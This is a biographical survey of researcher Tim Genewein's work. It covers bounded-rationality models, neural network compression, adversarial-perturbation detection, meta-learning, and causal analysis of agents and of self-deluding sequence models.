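# Tim Genewein: from bounded rationality research in Tübingen to Google DeepMind

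## Education in Graz and doctoral research in Tübingen

Tim Genewein is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. He studied in Graz, Austria, and moved to Tübingen, Germany, in 2012 for a doctorate under Daniel Braun, who studies how people and machines learn to move and make decisions. He then worked on shrinking neural networks at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, and by 2019 he had joined DeepMind. Nearly all of his papers have several authors, so most of the ideas associated with him are joint work.

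Genewein earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at Graz University of Technology in Telematics, a course that combines computer science with electrical engineering. He finished the bachelor's in October 2009 and the master's in March 2012, and in between he worked part-time as a software developer at two local firms, according to the curriculum vitae on the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' page *Tim Genewein*. His master's thesis was titled "Structure Learning for Robotic Motor Control". Structure learning means learning what a family of tasks has in common, rather than the settings of one task. For example, someone who has ridden many bicycles can ride an unfamiliar one within seconds, because only the saddle height and the gearing are new.

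Genewein joined Braun's research group, Sensorimotor Learning and Decision-Making, in January 2012, two months before he received the master's degree. The group belonged to the Max Planck Institutes for Biological Cybernetics and for Intelligent Systems, both in Tübingen. His 172-page dissertation is titled *Structure learning with hierarchical models for computational motor control*. The university's catalogue gives 2016 as its year of issue but also lists it as a 2017 dissertation, and the text is not openly accessible. While working on it, he also wrote papers on bounded rationality, which is decision-making by an agent with limited time, memory or computing power.

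Within months of arriving in Tübingen, Genewein published with Pedro Ortega and Jordi Grau-Moya, who were also there. *A Nonparametric Conjugate Prior Distribution for the Maximizing Argument* (Ortega, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for finding the input that maximizes an unknown function when every measurement is noisy. The usual Bayesian approach keeps a probability distribution over all the functions that might fit the data, then searches those functions for their peaks. This method instead puts the distribution directly on the location of the peak. To compute this distribution, it estimates the function's height at each point from nearby measurements, multiplies the estimate by a number that stands for the amount of evidence, and takes the exponential. Measurements in new places raise that number, but repeats in the same place barely do, since they reveal little about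 where the function's highest point is. In a single run on a 50-dimensional test function with many false peaks, the method got close to the best value after about 100 samples. But it needs a well-chosen width for averaging nearby measurements, and the group had no clear rule for choosing one. Genewein worked with Ortega again at DeepMind.

### Structure learning in human movement

In the first experiment of *A sensorimotor paradigm for Bayesian model selection*, Genewein and Braun (2012) had people steer a mostly invisible cursor to one of two targets in virtual reality. The computer shifted the cursor sideways from the hand by a random amount drawn from one of two distributions, the first with mostly small shifts and the second with mostly larger ones. People chose a target to indicate which distribution they thought the shift came from. In some trials they saw only a band of possible cursor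 positions, 3, 5 or 8 centimetres wide. They preferred the first distribution when the band was narrow and the second when it was wide. After the experimenters made the first distribution much broader, people who saw the 8-centimetre band no longer preferred either. Bayesian model selection explained these choices better than simple rules of thumb did. It scores each model by how well it accounts for an observation, averaged over all the shifts the model allows.

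Scoring models this way has a side effect that statisticians call Bayesian Occam's razor. In *Bayesian Occam's Razor for structure selection in human motor learning*, Genewein and Braun trace this effect to a constraint on every model: the probabilities it assigns to all the data it could produce must add up to one. A flexible model can produce many kinds of data, so it assigns less probability to each. When a simple and a flexible model fit an observation equally well, the simple one therefore comes out as more probable, without a separate rule favouring simplicity.

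*Occam's Razor in sensorimotor learning* (2014), published in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, tested whether people's movements follow the same principle. Participants drew lines through clouds of noisy dots. Each cloud came from a hidden curve, generated by either a simple model that produced smooth lines or a complex one that produced wiggly lines. Participants learned which model lay behind each cloud during training, but were not told in the test trials. When both models fitted the dots equally well, they clearly preferred the simple one, at rates that matched the Bayesian calculation. In two control experiments, the researchers found that neither the lower effort of drawing smooth lines nor a general liking for them could account for the preference. In a separate study of how people learn mathematical functions, *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* (2014), Narain,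 Smeets and colleagues found that the polynomials behind the training data predicted participants' responses best, and that most participants could name the right function afterwards.

In these experiments people chose between structures they already knew. In *Structure Learning in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration* (2015), Genewein, Hez and colleagues tested whether people could learn a new one. Twenty-four students, in four groups of six, each made 4,000 reaching movements over four days. On every trial the computer displaced the cursor from the hand by a new amount, both sideways and vertically. Halfway through the movement, the students saw the cursor for 150 milliseconds in half of the trials. In a third of the trials they instead saw a flickering bar that showed the shift in one direction but not the other, and in the rest they saw nothing.

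For the main group, the two directions were almost perfectly correlated, so a cursor that jumped left also jumped up. Participants who had learned this could infer the hidden direction from the visible one. A comparison group trained on uncorrelated shifts, and both groups then faced correlated shifts in the test trials. On the last day, the main group left about 64% of the hidden sideways shift and 53% of the hidden vertical shift uncorrected, compared with roughly 94% of both in the comparison group. Participants who fully knew the correlation would have left close to 0% uncorrected, so the main group had learned it only in part. They were still improving when the experiment ended.

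The difference between the two groups was statistically significant in both directions (p = 0.041 and p = 0.009), but the groups were very small, and the researchers put the first six participants in one and the next six in the other instead of assigning them at random. There were two other groups. One trained on the correlated shifts but got no hit-or-miss signal in the test trials, and it hardly improved. The researchers told the other group the rule. Its members started moving along the right diagonal, but they got no better at the hidden direction over the four days, and at first they were worse than the main group at correcting even the visible direction, which counts against the idea that the main group had simply worked out a trick.

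In the trials without feedback, people in the main group scattered their movements along the diagonal, whereas a perfect Bayesian would aim at the average shift every time. This pattern grew stronger with practice, with the correlation going from −0.12 in the first session to −0.42 in the last. People may have been acting on a random draw from their beliefs, as a bounded rational agent would, or partly repeating the correction from an earlier trial. Genewein and colleagues found evidence for both.

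### Decisions with a price on information

A perfectly rational agent compares all its options and takes the best, but chess and most real-life decisions involve far too many options for that. Ortega and Braun had proposed a way to account for the effort of deciding, borrowed from thermodynamics. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) connected this proposal to the mathematics of data compression. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) extended it to systems with several stages. Genewein and Braun conceived the 2015 project, and Grau-Moya was the third of its four authors.

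The agent starts with a habit: a probability p₀(a) for each action a, before it has looked at the situation. This is its prior. It then observes the situation w and shifts to a new set of probabilities p(a|w), its posterior. Each action has a utility U(w,a), which measures how good the action is in that situation. The agent picks the posterior that maximizes

Σₐ p(a|w) U(w,a) − (1/β) Σₐ p(a|w) log [p(a|w) / p₀(a)]

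The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and here it serves as the cost of changing behaviour. The number β, called the inverse temperature, sets how cheap that change is. The best posterior has a simple form:

p(a|w) ∝ p₀(a) · exp(β U(w,a))

The agent reweights its habitual probability of each action by the exponential of β times the action's utility, much as the 2012 method turned estimated heights into probabilities. As β goes to zero, the reweighting disappears and the agent follows its habit whatever it observes. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the best action, and the agent is perfectly rational.

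The main example in the 2015 paper is a shop's recommender system, which recommends another item after a customer buys one. The ideal match, such as a sleeve for a laptop, is worth 3 utils (units of utility). The best-selling item in the same category is worth 2.2, and the best-seller of the broader super-category, such as all electrical goods, is worth 1.6. For one customer, with only these three actions and a prior of one third for each, the formula gives probabilities of about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15 at β = 1, and about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.001 at β = 5. Expected utility rises from 2.58 to 2.98 utils, while the KL divergence rises from 0.15 to 1.0 nats (units of information, each about 1.44 bits).

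With a fixed, uniform prior like this one, the ideal match remains the most likely choice at every β above zero. Scarce resources make the agent less reliable, but it won't form categories unless the prior also changes.

If the agent must use one habit, or prior, for all the situations it will meet, the best choice is the average of its posteriors, weighted by how often each situation occurs. This prior minimizes the average KL divergence from the posteriors. That minimum equals the mutual information between situations and actions, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is high when the agent responds differently to every situation and zero when it always responds the same way.

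Engineers study this problem in rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression. Someone sending a picture over a slow line has to discard detail, and tries to discard what the viewer will miss least. Similarly, the agent keeps the distinctions in its observations that affect utility, drops the others, and responds the same way to situations it no longer tells apart. Genewein and colleagues call this abstraction.

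The shop, which has thirteen items in four categories and two super-categories, shows the effect. The table compares three simple policies. It assumes that customers buy all the items equally often, that each item has its own ideal match, and that the system never randomizes its choices. The net value is the utility minus 1/β times the mutual information.

| Recommendation | Utility | Mutual information (nats) | Net value at β = 1.3 | Net value at β = 5 |
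|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal match | 3.0 | 2.56 | 1.03 | 2.49 |
| Best-seller of the category | 2.2 | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.92 |
| Best-seller of the super-category | 1.6 | 0.69 | 1.07 | 1.46 |

With ample resources, the ideal match is clearly the better choice. At β = 1.3 it takes too much information processing, and the category's best-seller is better. The same happens in the paper's full solution, in which the system may mix its choices. At β = 1.3 it recommends category best-sellers for most of the thirteen purchases and specific matches for only three. As β rises, the set of recommendations in use stays the same for a while and then changes abruptly. The 2013 paper has a smaller example with two tasks, a specialist action for each (worth 1 in its own task and 0 in the other) and a compromise worth 0.7 in both. At β = 100 the agent uses the specialist actions, and at β = 1 it always takes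 the compromise.

The recommender groups grapes with strawberries without being told that they are similar, because one recommendation serves both fairly well. Clustering methods, by contrast, group things by similarity. The example also reverses the usual view that abstraction is extra work. However, the grouping depends on the designer's utilities. The category best-sellers were already on the list of actions, with good scores, so the example shows that an agent short of resources will choose general actions, but not where such actions come from.

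The rest of the 2015 paper applies the same trade-off to perception. An animal meets insects, rodents and large cats of various sizes and must decide whether to hunt or flee. The optimal sensor in the simulation groups all large cats together, since the animal should flee from all of them, whereas a conventional sensor would report size as accurately as it could. When the researchers heavily penalized adapting actions, the sensor also stopped separating insects from rodents and distinguished only predators from prey. What is worth perceiving therefore depends on how the animal can act. These multi-stage results are less secure than the single-stage ones because the standard algorithm is proven to find the best solution only for a single stage. With several stages, the researchers sometimes got different answers from different starting points.

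### Does information measure the cost of thinking?

The KL divergence depends only on the agent's initial and final behaviour. Two algorithms that produce the same change therefore have the same KL divergence, even if one takes a thousand times as long. Resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, avoids this problem. Researchers who use it first specify which operations a mind can perform and what resources each one requires, and then look for the algorithm that makes the best use of them. By that standard, the KL divergence may have little to do with the time or energy that a real brain or computer uses.

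Genewein and colleagues concede much of this. They describe mutual information as a lower bound for any implementation, and say that an inefficient algorithm should show up as a higher price per unit of information. They also admit that this price can be hard to determine in practice. This makes the theory less useful for predicting the resources a particular system will use, because a price that nobody can measure independently can be adjusted to fit almost any result.

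Their best reply is that the information cost does set a lower bound on the computation needed by one kind of sampling algorithm. In this algorithm, the agent draws actions from its habit until one passes a test based on its utility. The average number of draws is at least the exponential of the KL divergence. For the single customer above, with the test set at the highest utility on offer, the agent needs about 1.8 draws at β = 1 and 2.9 at β = 5, against lower bounds of 1.2 and 2.7. If the agent does not know the highest utility and sets its test above it, the number of draws grows exponentially with β.

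The reply does not account for how the agent acquires the habit. Genewein and Braun say that their framework leaves out the computation needed to find the best prior, and the standard way to compute it evaluates every action in every situation. An agent that did this would do more computation than the perfectly rational agent it was meant to improve on. The theory is easier to defend as a description of efficient behaviour after evolution or long practice has formed the habit.

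Grau Moya's dissertation from the same group, *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty* (2016), discusses problems with two rival approaches. In the first, agents reason about how much to think. Grau Moya objects that this reasoning also uses resources, which calls for another layer of reasoning, and so on without end. The second approach is to search for the best program that a given machine can run. Grau Moya accepts this as formally correct, but such programs are very hard to find.

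Braun kept working on the question after Genewein left. In 2019 he and Sebastian Gottwald started from elementary computations, small steps that each shift probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, and asked which cost functions always increase with such steps. The KL divergence is one of a family of functions that do. Information costs are better justified as a result, though a cost that rises with every step still need not be proportional to time or energy. Genewein's last work on the subject in Tübingen dealt with implementation. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' list *Publications* includes a 2016 paper by him and Braun on a biologically inspired feedback circuit that carries out this kind of optimization, and a talk he gave in Stockholm the same year on bounded rationality in systems that perceive and act.

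## Neural network compression at Bosch

By February 2017, Genewein had moved to the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence in Renningen, near Stuttgart. The affiliation first appears on a paper from that month about protecting image classifiers. Two of his four later Bosch papers are about making neural networks smaller. Bosch makes car parts and household appliances, and the computers inside such products have little memory or power. In a June 2018 talk at the supercomputing conference ISC High Performance, Volkswagen and TU Dresden described similarly tight limits on processing power and energy in self-driving cars.

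The February paper, *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), deals with images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier misread them. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues attached a small second network to a classifier and trained it to tell altered images from originals. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When alterations cut the classifier's accuracy from 91% to below 30%, the detector was right more than 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A partly self-driving car could respond to such a warning by handing control to a person. However, the group found that an attacker with access to the detector could reduce its accuracy to close to that of guessing, and special training only raised it back to somewhat over 70%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that attackers could get around this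 kind of detector, according to *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020).

### Variational Network Quantization

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results, layer after layer. Training usually leaves many of the weights redundant, so engineers can compress the network in two ways. Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. Quantization stores the remaining weights with fewer bits, for example 2 instead of the usual 32.

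*Variational Network Quantization* (Achterhold, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) prepares a network for both pruning and quantization in a single training run. In the finished network, every weight is −a, 0 or a, and training sets a separately for each layer. Genewein was the last of the paper's four authors and the corresponding author.

The method first replaces each weight w with a bell curve that has a mean θ and a variance σ². The mean is the current best value, and the variance indicates how uncertain that value is. The researchers usually took the starting means from a network that they had trained in the ordinary way. They then chose a prior with a sharp peak at each of the three target values:

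p(w) ∝ 1/|w + a| + 1/|w| + 1/|w − a|

Training adjusts all the means and variances to maximize

E[log p(data | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

where q stands for the bell curves. The first term measures how well the network predicts the training labels when its weights vary at random within their curves. The second is the KL divergence of the curves from the prior. A narrow curve far from every target makes this divergence large. Training can reduce it by moving the mean to a target or by widening the curve, but a wide curve makes the weight noisy, which spoils the predictions if the weight matters. Most weights therefore end up either very close to a target or with a large variance.

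After training, the researchers set a weight to zero if its standard deviation is more than about 2.7 times the size of its mean. They round every other weight to the nearest target. Suppose a is 0.2. A weight with a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes 0.2. One with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.5 becomes zero, even though 0.2 is the nearest target, because its value is too uncertain to matter much. Unlike many methods of the time, this one doesn't require retraining after rounding to recover lost accuracy.

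The case for using Bayesian statistics to compress a network rests on the principle of minimum description length, according to which the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest message describing both the model and the data. Suppose two people have the same images, but only one has the labels. That person could send the other a network that predicts the labels, followed by corrections for its mistakes. A more elaborate network may need fewer corrections, but it takes more bits to describe. In the formula above, the first term corresponds to the length of the corrections and the KL divergence to the length of the network's description, so maximizing the expression minimizes the total length of the message.

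The principle also explains why uncertainty about the weights is useful for compression. If a weight can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3 without harming the predictions, it doesn't need to be sent to six decimal places.

Both of Genewein's main subjects in Tübingen reappear in this argument. Achterhold and colleagues identify the penalty on complex networks with Bayesian Occam's razor, citing his 2014 experiment with lines drawn through noisy dots. They also relate their objective to rate-distortion theory, citing Genewein's 2015 paper on bounded rationality. Their objective has the same form as the one in that paper, with accurate prediction in place of utility and the prior over weights in place of habit.

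They point out that rate-distortion theory requires the best possible prior, whereas they designed their own and left only the value of a to training. The 2015 paper provided a way to understand the method, but the method itself extends Sparse Variational Dropout, Dmitry Molchanov and colleagues' 2017 pruning technique, which uses a prior with a single peak at zero.

### What the method achieved in 2018

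The first test used LeNet-5, a 1998 network with about 430,000 weights, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The error fell from 0.8% to 0.73%, or 7 fewer errors per 10,000 images, so accuracy was essentially unchanged. The table compares the result with four earlier methods, using figures from Achterhold and colleagues.

| Method | Error | Weights kept | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
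| Original network | 0.8% | 100% | 32 |
| Variational Network Quantization | 0.73% | 28.3% | 2 |
| The same, trained from a random start | 0.73% | 17.7% | 2 |
| Deep Compression | 0.74% | 8% | 5–8 |
| Sparse Variational Dropout (pruning only) | 0.75% | 0.7% | – |
| Soft weight-sharing | 0.97% | 0.5% | 3 |
| Bayesian Compression | 1.0% | 0.6% | 7–18 |

Storing each weight in 2 bits instead of 32 shrinks the network sixteenfold, from about 1.7 megabytes to 108 kilobytes. But Sparse Variational Dropout leaves only about 3,000 weights, which take 12 kilobytes at full precision, plus some space to record their positions. For storage alone, heavy pruning was the better choice on this network. Achterhold and colleagues did not report compression rates, because they thought a fair comparison would depend on too many factors, including the storage format. Weights with only three possible values do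 suit simple hardware, because most of the multiplications become additions and subtractions.

The researchers suggest that the method prunes fewer weights because rounding already limits what a network can represent. If each weight carries less information, the network may need more weights. Other work with three-valued weights had removed only 30% to 50% of the weights, and networks with two-valued weights had needed extra neurons to keep their accuracy. The explanation is plausible, but the group did not test it. They proposed allowing five, seven or nine values and checking whether the network then needed fewer weights.

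The second test, on a more modern network called DenseNet, was harder. The error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.81% before compression to 8.83% afterwards, with 46% of the weights kept. About three-quarters of the increase came from the special training that prepared the weights for rounding, which ended with the error at 8.32%, before any pruning or rounding. Part of the remaining loss probably came from the first layer, where a few weights had low variances but had not converged to a target value. Many rival methods left the first and last layers at full precision, whereas this one compressed the entire network.

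Achterhold and colleagues name their approximation of the KL divergence as another possible weakness. They used it because the divergence has no exact formula for their prior, and it was off by as much as 1.07 nats in the range that mattered. They also tried estimating the divergence from a random sample. On LeNet-5 this allowed more pruning at similar accuracy, but on DenseNet the accuracy collapsed after pruning and rounding.

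### Removing whole channels

Zeros scattered through a layer save storage, but they save little time on graphics processors, which are built to handle large blocks of numbers at once. Mummadi, Genewein and colleagues (2019), in *Group Pruning using a Bounded-Lp norm for Group Gating and Regularization*, therefore removed whole channels, the groups of weights that each detect one feature of an image. They used ordinary training instead of Bayesian inference. Each channel's output passes through a gate, which multiplies it by

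1 − exp(−g²)

Training adjusts g along with the weights, under a penalty that pushes g towards zero. Gates on unimportant channels close completely, and engineers can then remove those channels.

The group also changed the penalty. A standard penalty shrinks large and small values at the same rate, so it weakens important channels too. Theirs levels off for large values, so it mainly shrinks small ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the two techniques removed 30% of the parameters from the ResNet-164 network, 69% from DenseNet-40 and 75% from MobileNetV2, without a significant drop in accuracy.

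MobileNetV2 was already designed to be small, so its result shows that an efficient design doesn't rule out heavy pruning. Achterhold and colleagues had suggested that DenseNet kept so many weights either because its efficient design left little to remove or because rounding used up its spare capacity. The MobileNetV2 result fits the second explanation better, though the two papers used different networks and data.

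### Fewer labels and better codes

Genewein's other two Bosch papers are on topics besides compression. In *The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification* (2018), Beluch, Genewein and colleagues tried to reduce the number of images that people have to label. They trained five networks with different random starting weights, asked for labels on the images over which the five disagreed most, and repeated the process. With 14,500 labelled images from CIFAR-10, this approach reached 91.5% accuracy, compared with 88.4% and 88.2% for two rival methods. It also worked on eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, where it picked out the less common unhealthy cases more often than chance would. The method saves labels but requires training five networks in every round.

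*Sinkhorn AutoEncoders* (Patrini, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for training networks that turn data into a short code and then rebuild the data from it. Such a network can also generate new data from random codes if these resemble the codes it produces from real data. The method measures how far one set of codes would have to move to match the other, and trains the network to reduce both this distance and the errors in rebuilding. It needs only samples of the codes, so researchers can choose from many kinds of distribution for them. Genewein was the seventh of eight authors.

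### From Bosch to DeepMind

Genewein's work on compression led to a place on a panel with Max Welling, Edwin Park and Song Han at a NeurIPS workshop on compact networks on 7 December 2018 (*Panel discussion*, NeurIPS, 2018). He also reviewed submissions for the workshop, and its organizers thank him in *NIPS 2018 workshop on Compact Deep Neural Networks with industrial applications* (Fan, Lin and colleagues, 2018).

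Genewein kept speaking about neural network compression after joining DeepMind. The abstract of his 2019 CERN talk, *Google DeepMind: Compressing neural networks*, raises a question that the Bosch papers leave open. Since trained networks have so many redundant weights, it should be possible to train smaller ones from the start, but this did not work and nobody had a theoretical explanation why. The talk also covered Bayesian methods and the practical difficulties of compression.

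In an undated talk in Leipzig, *Neural Network Compression*, Genewein discussed a related puzzle. Large networks can memorize random labels, which takes a great deal of capacity, but networks trained on real labels often compress well. Genewein noted that Bayesian methods limit a network's effective capacity during training, so it can no longer memorize large sets of random labels. Minimum description length gives a reason for this. Random labels have no pattern, so a network that memorizes them takes about as many bits to describe as the labels themselves.

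The earliest dated document found that lists Genewein at DeepMind is the programme of CERN's *3rd IML Machine Learning Workshop*, which schedules his talk for 15 April 2019. His two conference papers from 2018 still give Bosch as his affiliation, so he probably moved in 2018 or early 2019. Footnotes in the group pruning paper and in a later version of the Sinkhorn paper confirm the move but give no date.

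## Meta-learning and causality with Pedro Ortega at DeepMind

Genewein's first paper from DeepMind came out on 8 May 2019, about three weeks after his talk at CERN. From then until 2022 he published mainly with Pedro Ortega, his co-author from 2012, and with Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. Grégoire Delétang, Vladimir Mikulik and Tom McGrath were frequent co-authors, and so was Jordi Grau-Moya, who had also moved from Tübingen to DeepMind.

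The papers from 2019 and 2020 give the group's affiliation only as DeepMind, but *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) lists all nine authors, including Genewein, Ortega and Legg, under "AGI Safety Analysis" in London. They argued that machine learning systems become harder to predict as they grow more powerful, and that people need to understand why a system behaves as it does before they can deploy it safely. The group wanted methods for finding the causes of behavior in any kind of agent, and admitted that they had often misread agents because they lacked a rigorous method.

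### Why training on many tasks leads to Bayesian forecasts

Meta-learning means training a network on many tasks so that it adapts to a new one from the data it is shown, without changing its weights. It resembles the structure learning that Genewein had studied in people. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues explain why this training should produce a Bayes-optimal predictor, the one with the lowest expected error for a given distribution of tasks. Genewein was the fourth of the paper's 24 authors.

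Suppose that each task is a coin with its own bias, and that the biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In every round of training, the computer picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly, and the network forecasts each toss from the ones before. The network never sees the bias. Its penalty for each toss is

−log π(x)

where π(x) is the probability that it gave to the outcome x that actually occurred.

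In rounds where three of the first four tosses were heads, the coins have different biases, but most favour heads, and the fifth toss comes up heads two-thirds of the time on average. The network cannot distinguish these coins, so the forecast with the lowest average penalty is two-thirds. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which here is 4/6. A forecast of three-quarters, the share of heads so far, would have an average penalty of 0.654 nats, against 0.637 for two-thirds. The difference is the KL divergence between the two forecasts.

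The same reasoning works for any collection of tasks. If θ stands for the task, the best forecast is

π(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) · P(next | θ, past)

This is an average of the forecasts for the individual tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the data so far. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network or write down a prior, because the prior is how often each task occurs in training. For most realistic problems, this weighted sum is too large to calculate, but fitting a network to examples is routine, although it takes a lot of data and computing power.

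The network also needs a memory. For the coin, it only has to store the numbers of heads and tails, since their order doesn't matter. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The plot closely resembled the grid of head and tail counts that the theory predicts.

The argument assumes that training finds the best possible solution, which the group calls a very strong assumption, and that the network is large enough to represent it. In the worst case, the number of histories the network must treat differently grows exponentially with their length. The group also warns of a safety risk. A network with limited memory can begin to meta-learn from a single long stream of data, even if nobody planned it, and its designers then have little control over what it learns.

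### Comparing trained networks with the optimum

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the optimal solution. In ten tasks, the network forecast random draws, such as coin tosses or numbers from a bell curve. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and had to balance trying out both against playing the one that looked better. Every episode lasted 20 steps. For each task, the group trained ten networks from different random starts and evaluated them on 500 episodes.

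In the forecasting tasks, the researchers gave the network and the optimal predictor the same observations and summed the KL divergences between their forecasts. On the slot machines, where several strategies can be equally good, they compared rewards instead. By both measures, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimum. The ten networks for each task differed early in training but converged on the same behaviour.

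Two systems can behave alike but work differently inside, so the group also compared the memory of each network with that of the optimal agent. A network's memory held 64 numbers in the forecasting tasks and 512 in the slot-machine tasks, while the optimal agent needed only two to four. The researchers reduced the network's memory to the same size as the agent's and trained a second, small network to translate the memory states of one system into those of the other. They then put each translated state into the other system and checked whether the output stayed the same.

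Translating from the network to the optimal agent worked well, but translating in the opposite direction sometimes produced different outputs, probably because the networks store more information than they need. For example, the optimal predictor stores heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as one state because both lead to the same forecast. A network may store them as two states, and the optimal predictor's single state doesn't contain the information needed to choose between them.

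Some of the internal evidence is weaker than it looks, because untrained networks gave similar results. The reduced memory captured 88% to 97% of the variation in trained networks and 93% to 98% in untrained ones. The translated states were also often about as accurate for untrained networks, probably because a large random network ends up in a different state after each history. The outputs after translation are therefore the better test.

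The experiments cover only tasks with known optimal solutions, and Mikulik and colleagues say that more complex tasks may not meet the theory's assumptions. They also tested networks whose only memory was the last few observations, and these performed much worse. Where the theory holds, meta-learning can build Bayesian models without anyone writing them by hand, and *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) proposes using it this way to study human thinking. Bayes-optimal agents consider only the average reward. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues changed the training so that agents also responded to the spread of possible rewards and to signs that a situation was unfamiliar.

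### Seeing and doing

In *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees*, Genewein, McGrath and colleagues (2020) worked out how to calculate probabilities after either an observation or an intervention in a probability tree, a diagram that shows every way a process can unfold as branching paths. For example, observing a falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand, which causality researchers call an intervention, reveals nothing about the weather.

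One algorithm handles events that someone observes. It removes all the paths on which the event did not happen and rescales the others, which also changes the probabilities of earlier steps. A second handles events that someone brings about. It changes only the branching points that settle whether the event happens, so the probabilities of earlier steps stay the same. A third works out what would have happened otherwise. It keeps what the observer has learned about the steps before the imagined change and resets the later ones. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causality, supplied an example that exposed an error in the third algorithm.

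The usual tool for such questions, a causal Bayesian network, connects variables with arrows whose direction is fixed. In a tree, X can cause Y on one branch and Y can cause X on another, so a single tree can represent both hypotheses. But trees can get very large. The algorithms' running time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, but a tree for 20 yes-or-no variables can have more than a million end points.

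Delétang and colleagues used these ideas to examine trained agents in six simple grid worlds. In one, a red and a blue agent step left or right together. One leads and the other usually copies it. Watching them doesn't reveal which one leads, so the probability that blue leads stays at 50%. If the analyst forces red to the left and blue goes right anyway, that probability rises to 82%.

The safety argument is clearest in an experiment with a T-shaped maze. Two agents had learned to collect a pill at one end of the crossbar, and both found it in about 99% of ordinary trials. During agent A's training, the type of floor had always indicated which side held the pill, whereas agent B had seen every combination of floor and side. When the analysts moved the pill without changing the floor to match, agent B still went to the correct side 99.6% of the time. Agent A did so only about half the time,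 because it had learned to follow the floor.

In another maze, a cue at the start indicated which way to turn at the end. An agent with no internal memory solved it almost perfectly by walking along the left or right wall, so its position stored the cue. When the analysts pushed it to the opposite wall, it found the reward in at most 11% of trials, while an agent with internal memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time.

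In both mazes, ordinary testing would have missed the flaw. But the analysts already suspected the floor and the wall, and had built these worlds themselves. Delétang and colleagues say that finding the right hypothesis takes ingenuity and a lot of work, and that they don't know how to automate it. This is the main obstacle to using the method on large systems, which have far more possible misleading cues.

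### Delusions in models that act

The distinction between seeing and doing also matters for a model's own actions. A sequence model predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. A model trained on recordings of experts can act by doing whatever it predicts an expert would do next. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show that this can go wrong because the model treats its own actions as evidence about the world. They call the resulting false beliefs delusions. Ortega and Braun had pointed out the problem in 2010. Genewein was the fourth of 19 authors on the 2021 paper.

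Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The experts know where it is and always open the right box, but the model sees only their choices and what they found. When it watches an expert open box 1, it can work out where the prize is:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

This is correct. Now suppose the model makes the choice. It has no information about where the prize is, so it predicts each choice with probability ½ and picks box 1 at random. If it then adds this choice to its history as though an expert had made it, the same formula gives probability 1 that the prize is in box 1. But the choice carried no information about the prize, so the probability is still ½.

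The error disappears if the model treats its choice as an intervention. Its own probability of opening box 1, call it q, is the same wherever the prize is, so q cancels out:

P(prize in 1 | model opens 1) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

The model can learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the human brain, which sends a copy of each movement command to its sensory system so people don't mistake their own movements for outside events. According to one hypothesis, this is why people can't tickle themselves.

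When a model chooses repeatedly, a delusion can outweigh real evidence. The paper's second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model first plays machine 3 and wins nothing. This should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But if the model treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33%, so losing makes the model more likely to play the same machine again. Over 20 rounds, the deluded model settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs, while the corrected model found the best machine in all three. These three runs only illustrate the pattern, which the calculation explains.

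The remedy is to change the training. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action and then takes its own action, which goes into the history. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals the right action for that step. The penalty depends on the probability the model gave the expert's action, not on the action the model took. Since the model's own actions in these histories never depend on the hidden facts, it learns not to treat those actions as evidence about the facts. It learns to predict observations in the ordinary way.

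This requires an expert who is available throughout training. The method fails with recordings alone, because once the model does something the recorded expert did not do, the rest of the recording no longer applies. More recordings do not help, since the hidden facts may differ between them. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

The problem affects language models because the people who wrote their training text knew things that the text does not mention. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps offering cheeseburgers after the customer has twice corrected the order to tacos. The chatbot treats its own earlier sentences, which are in its context, as though someone who knew the menu had written them. Training a new model on such output reinforces the mistake.

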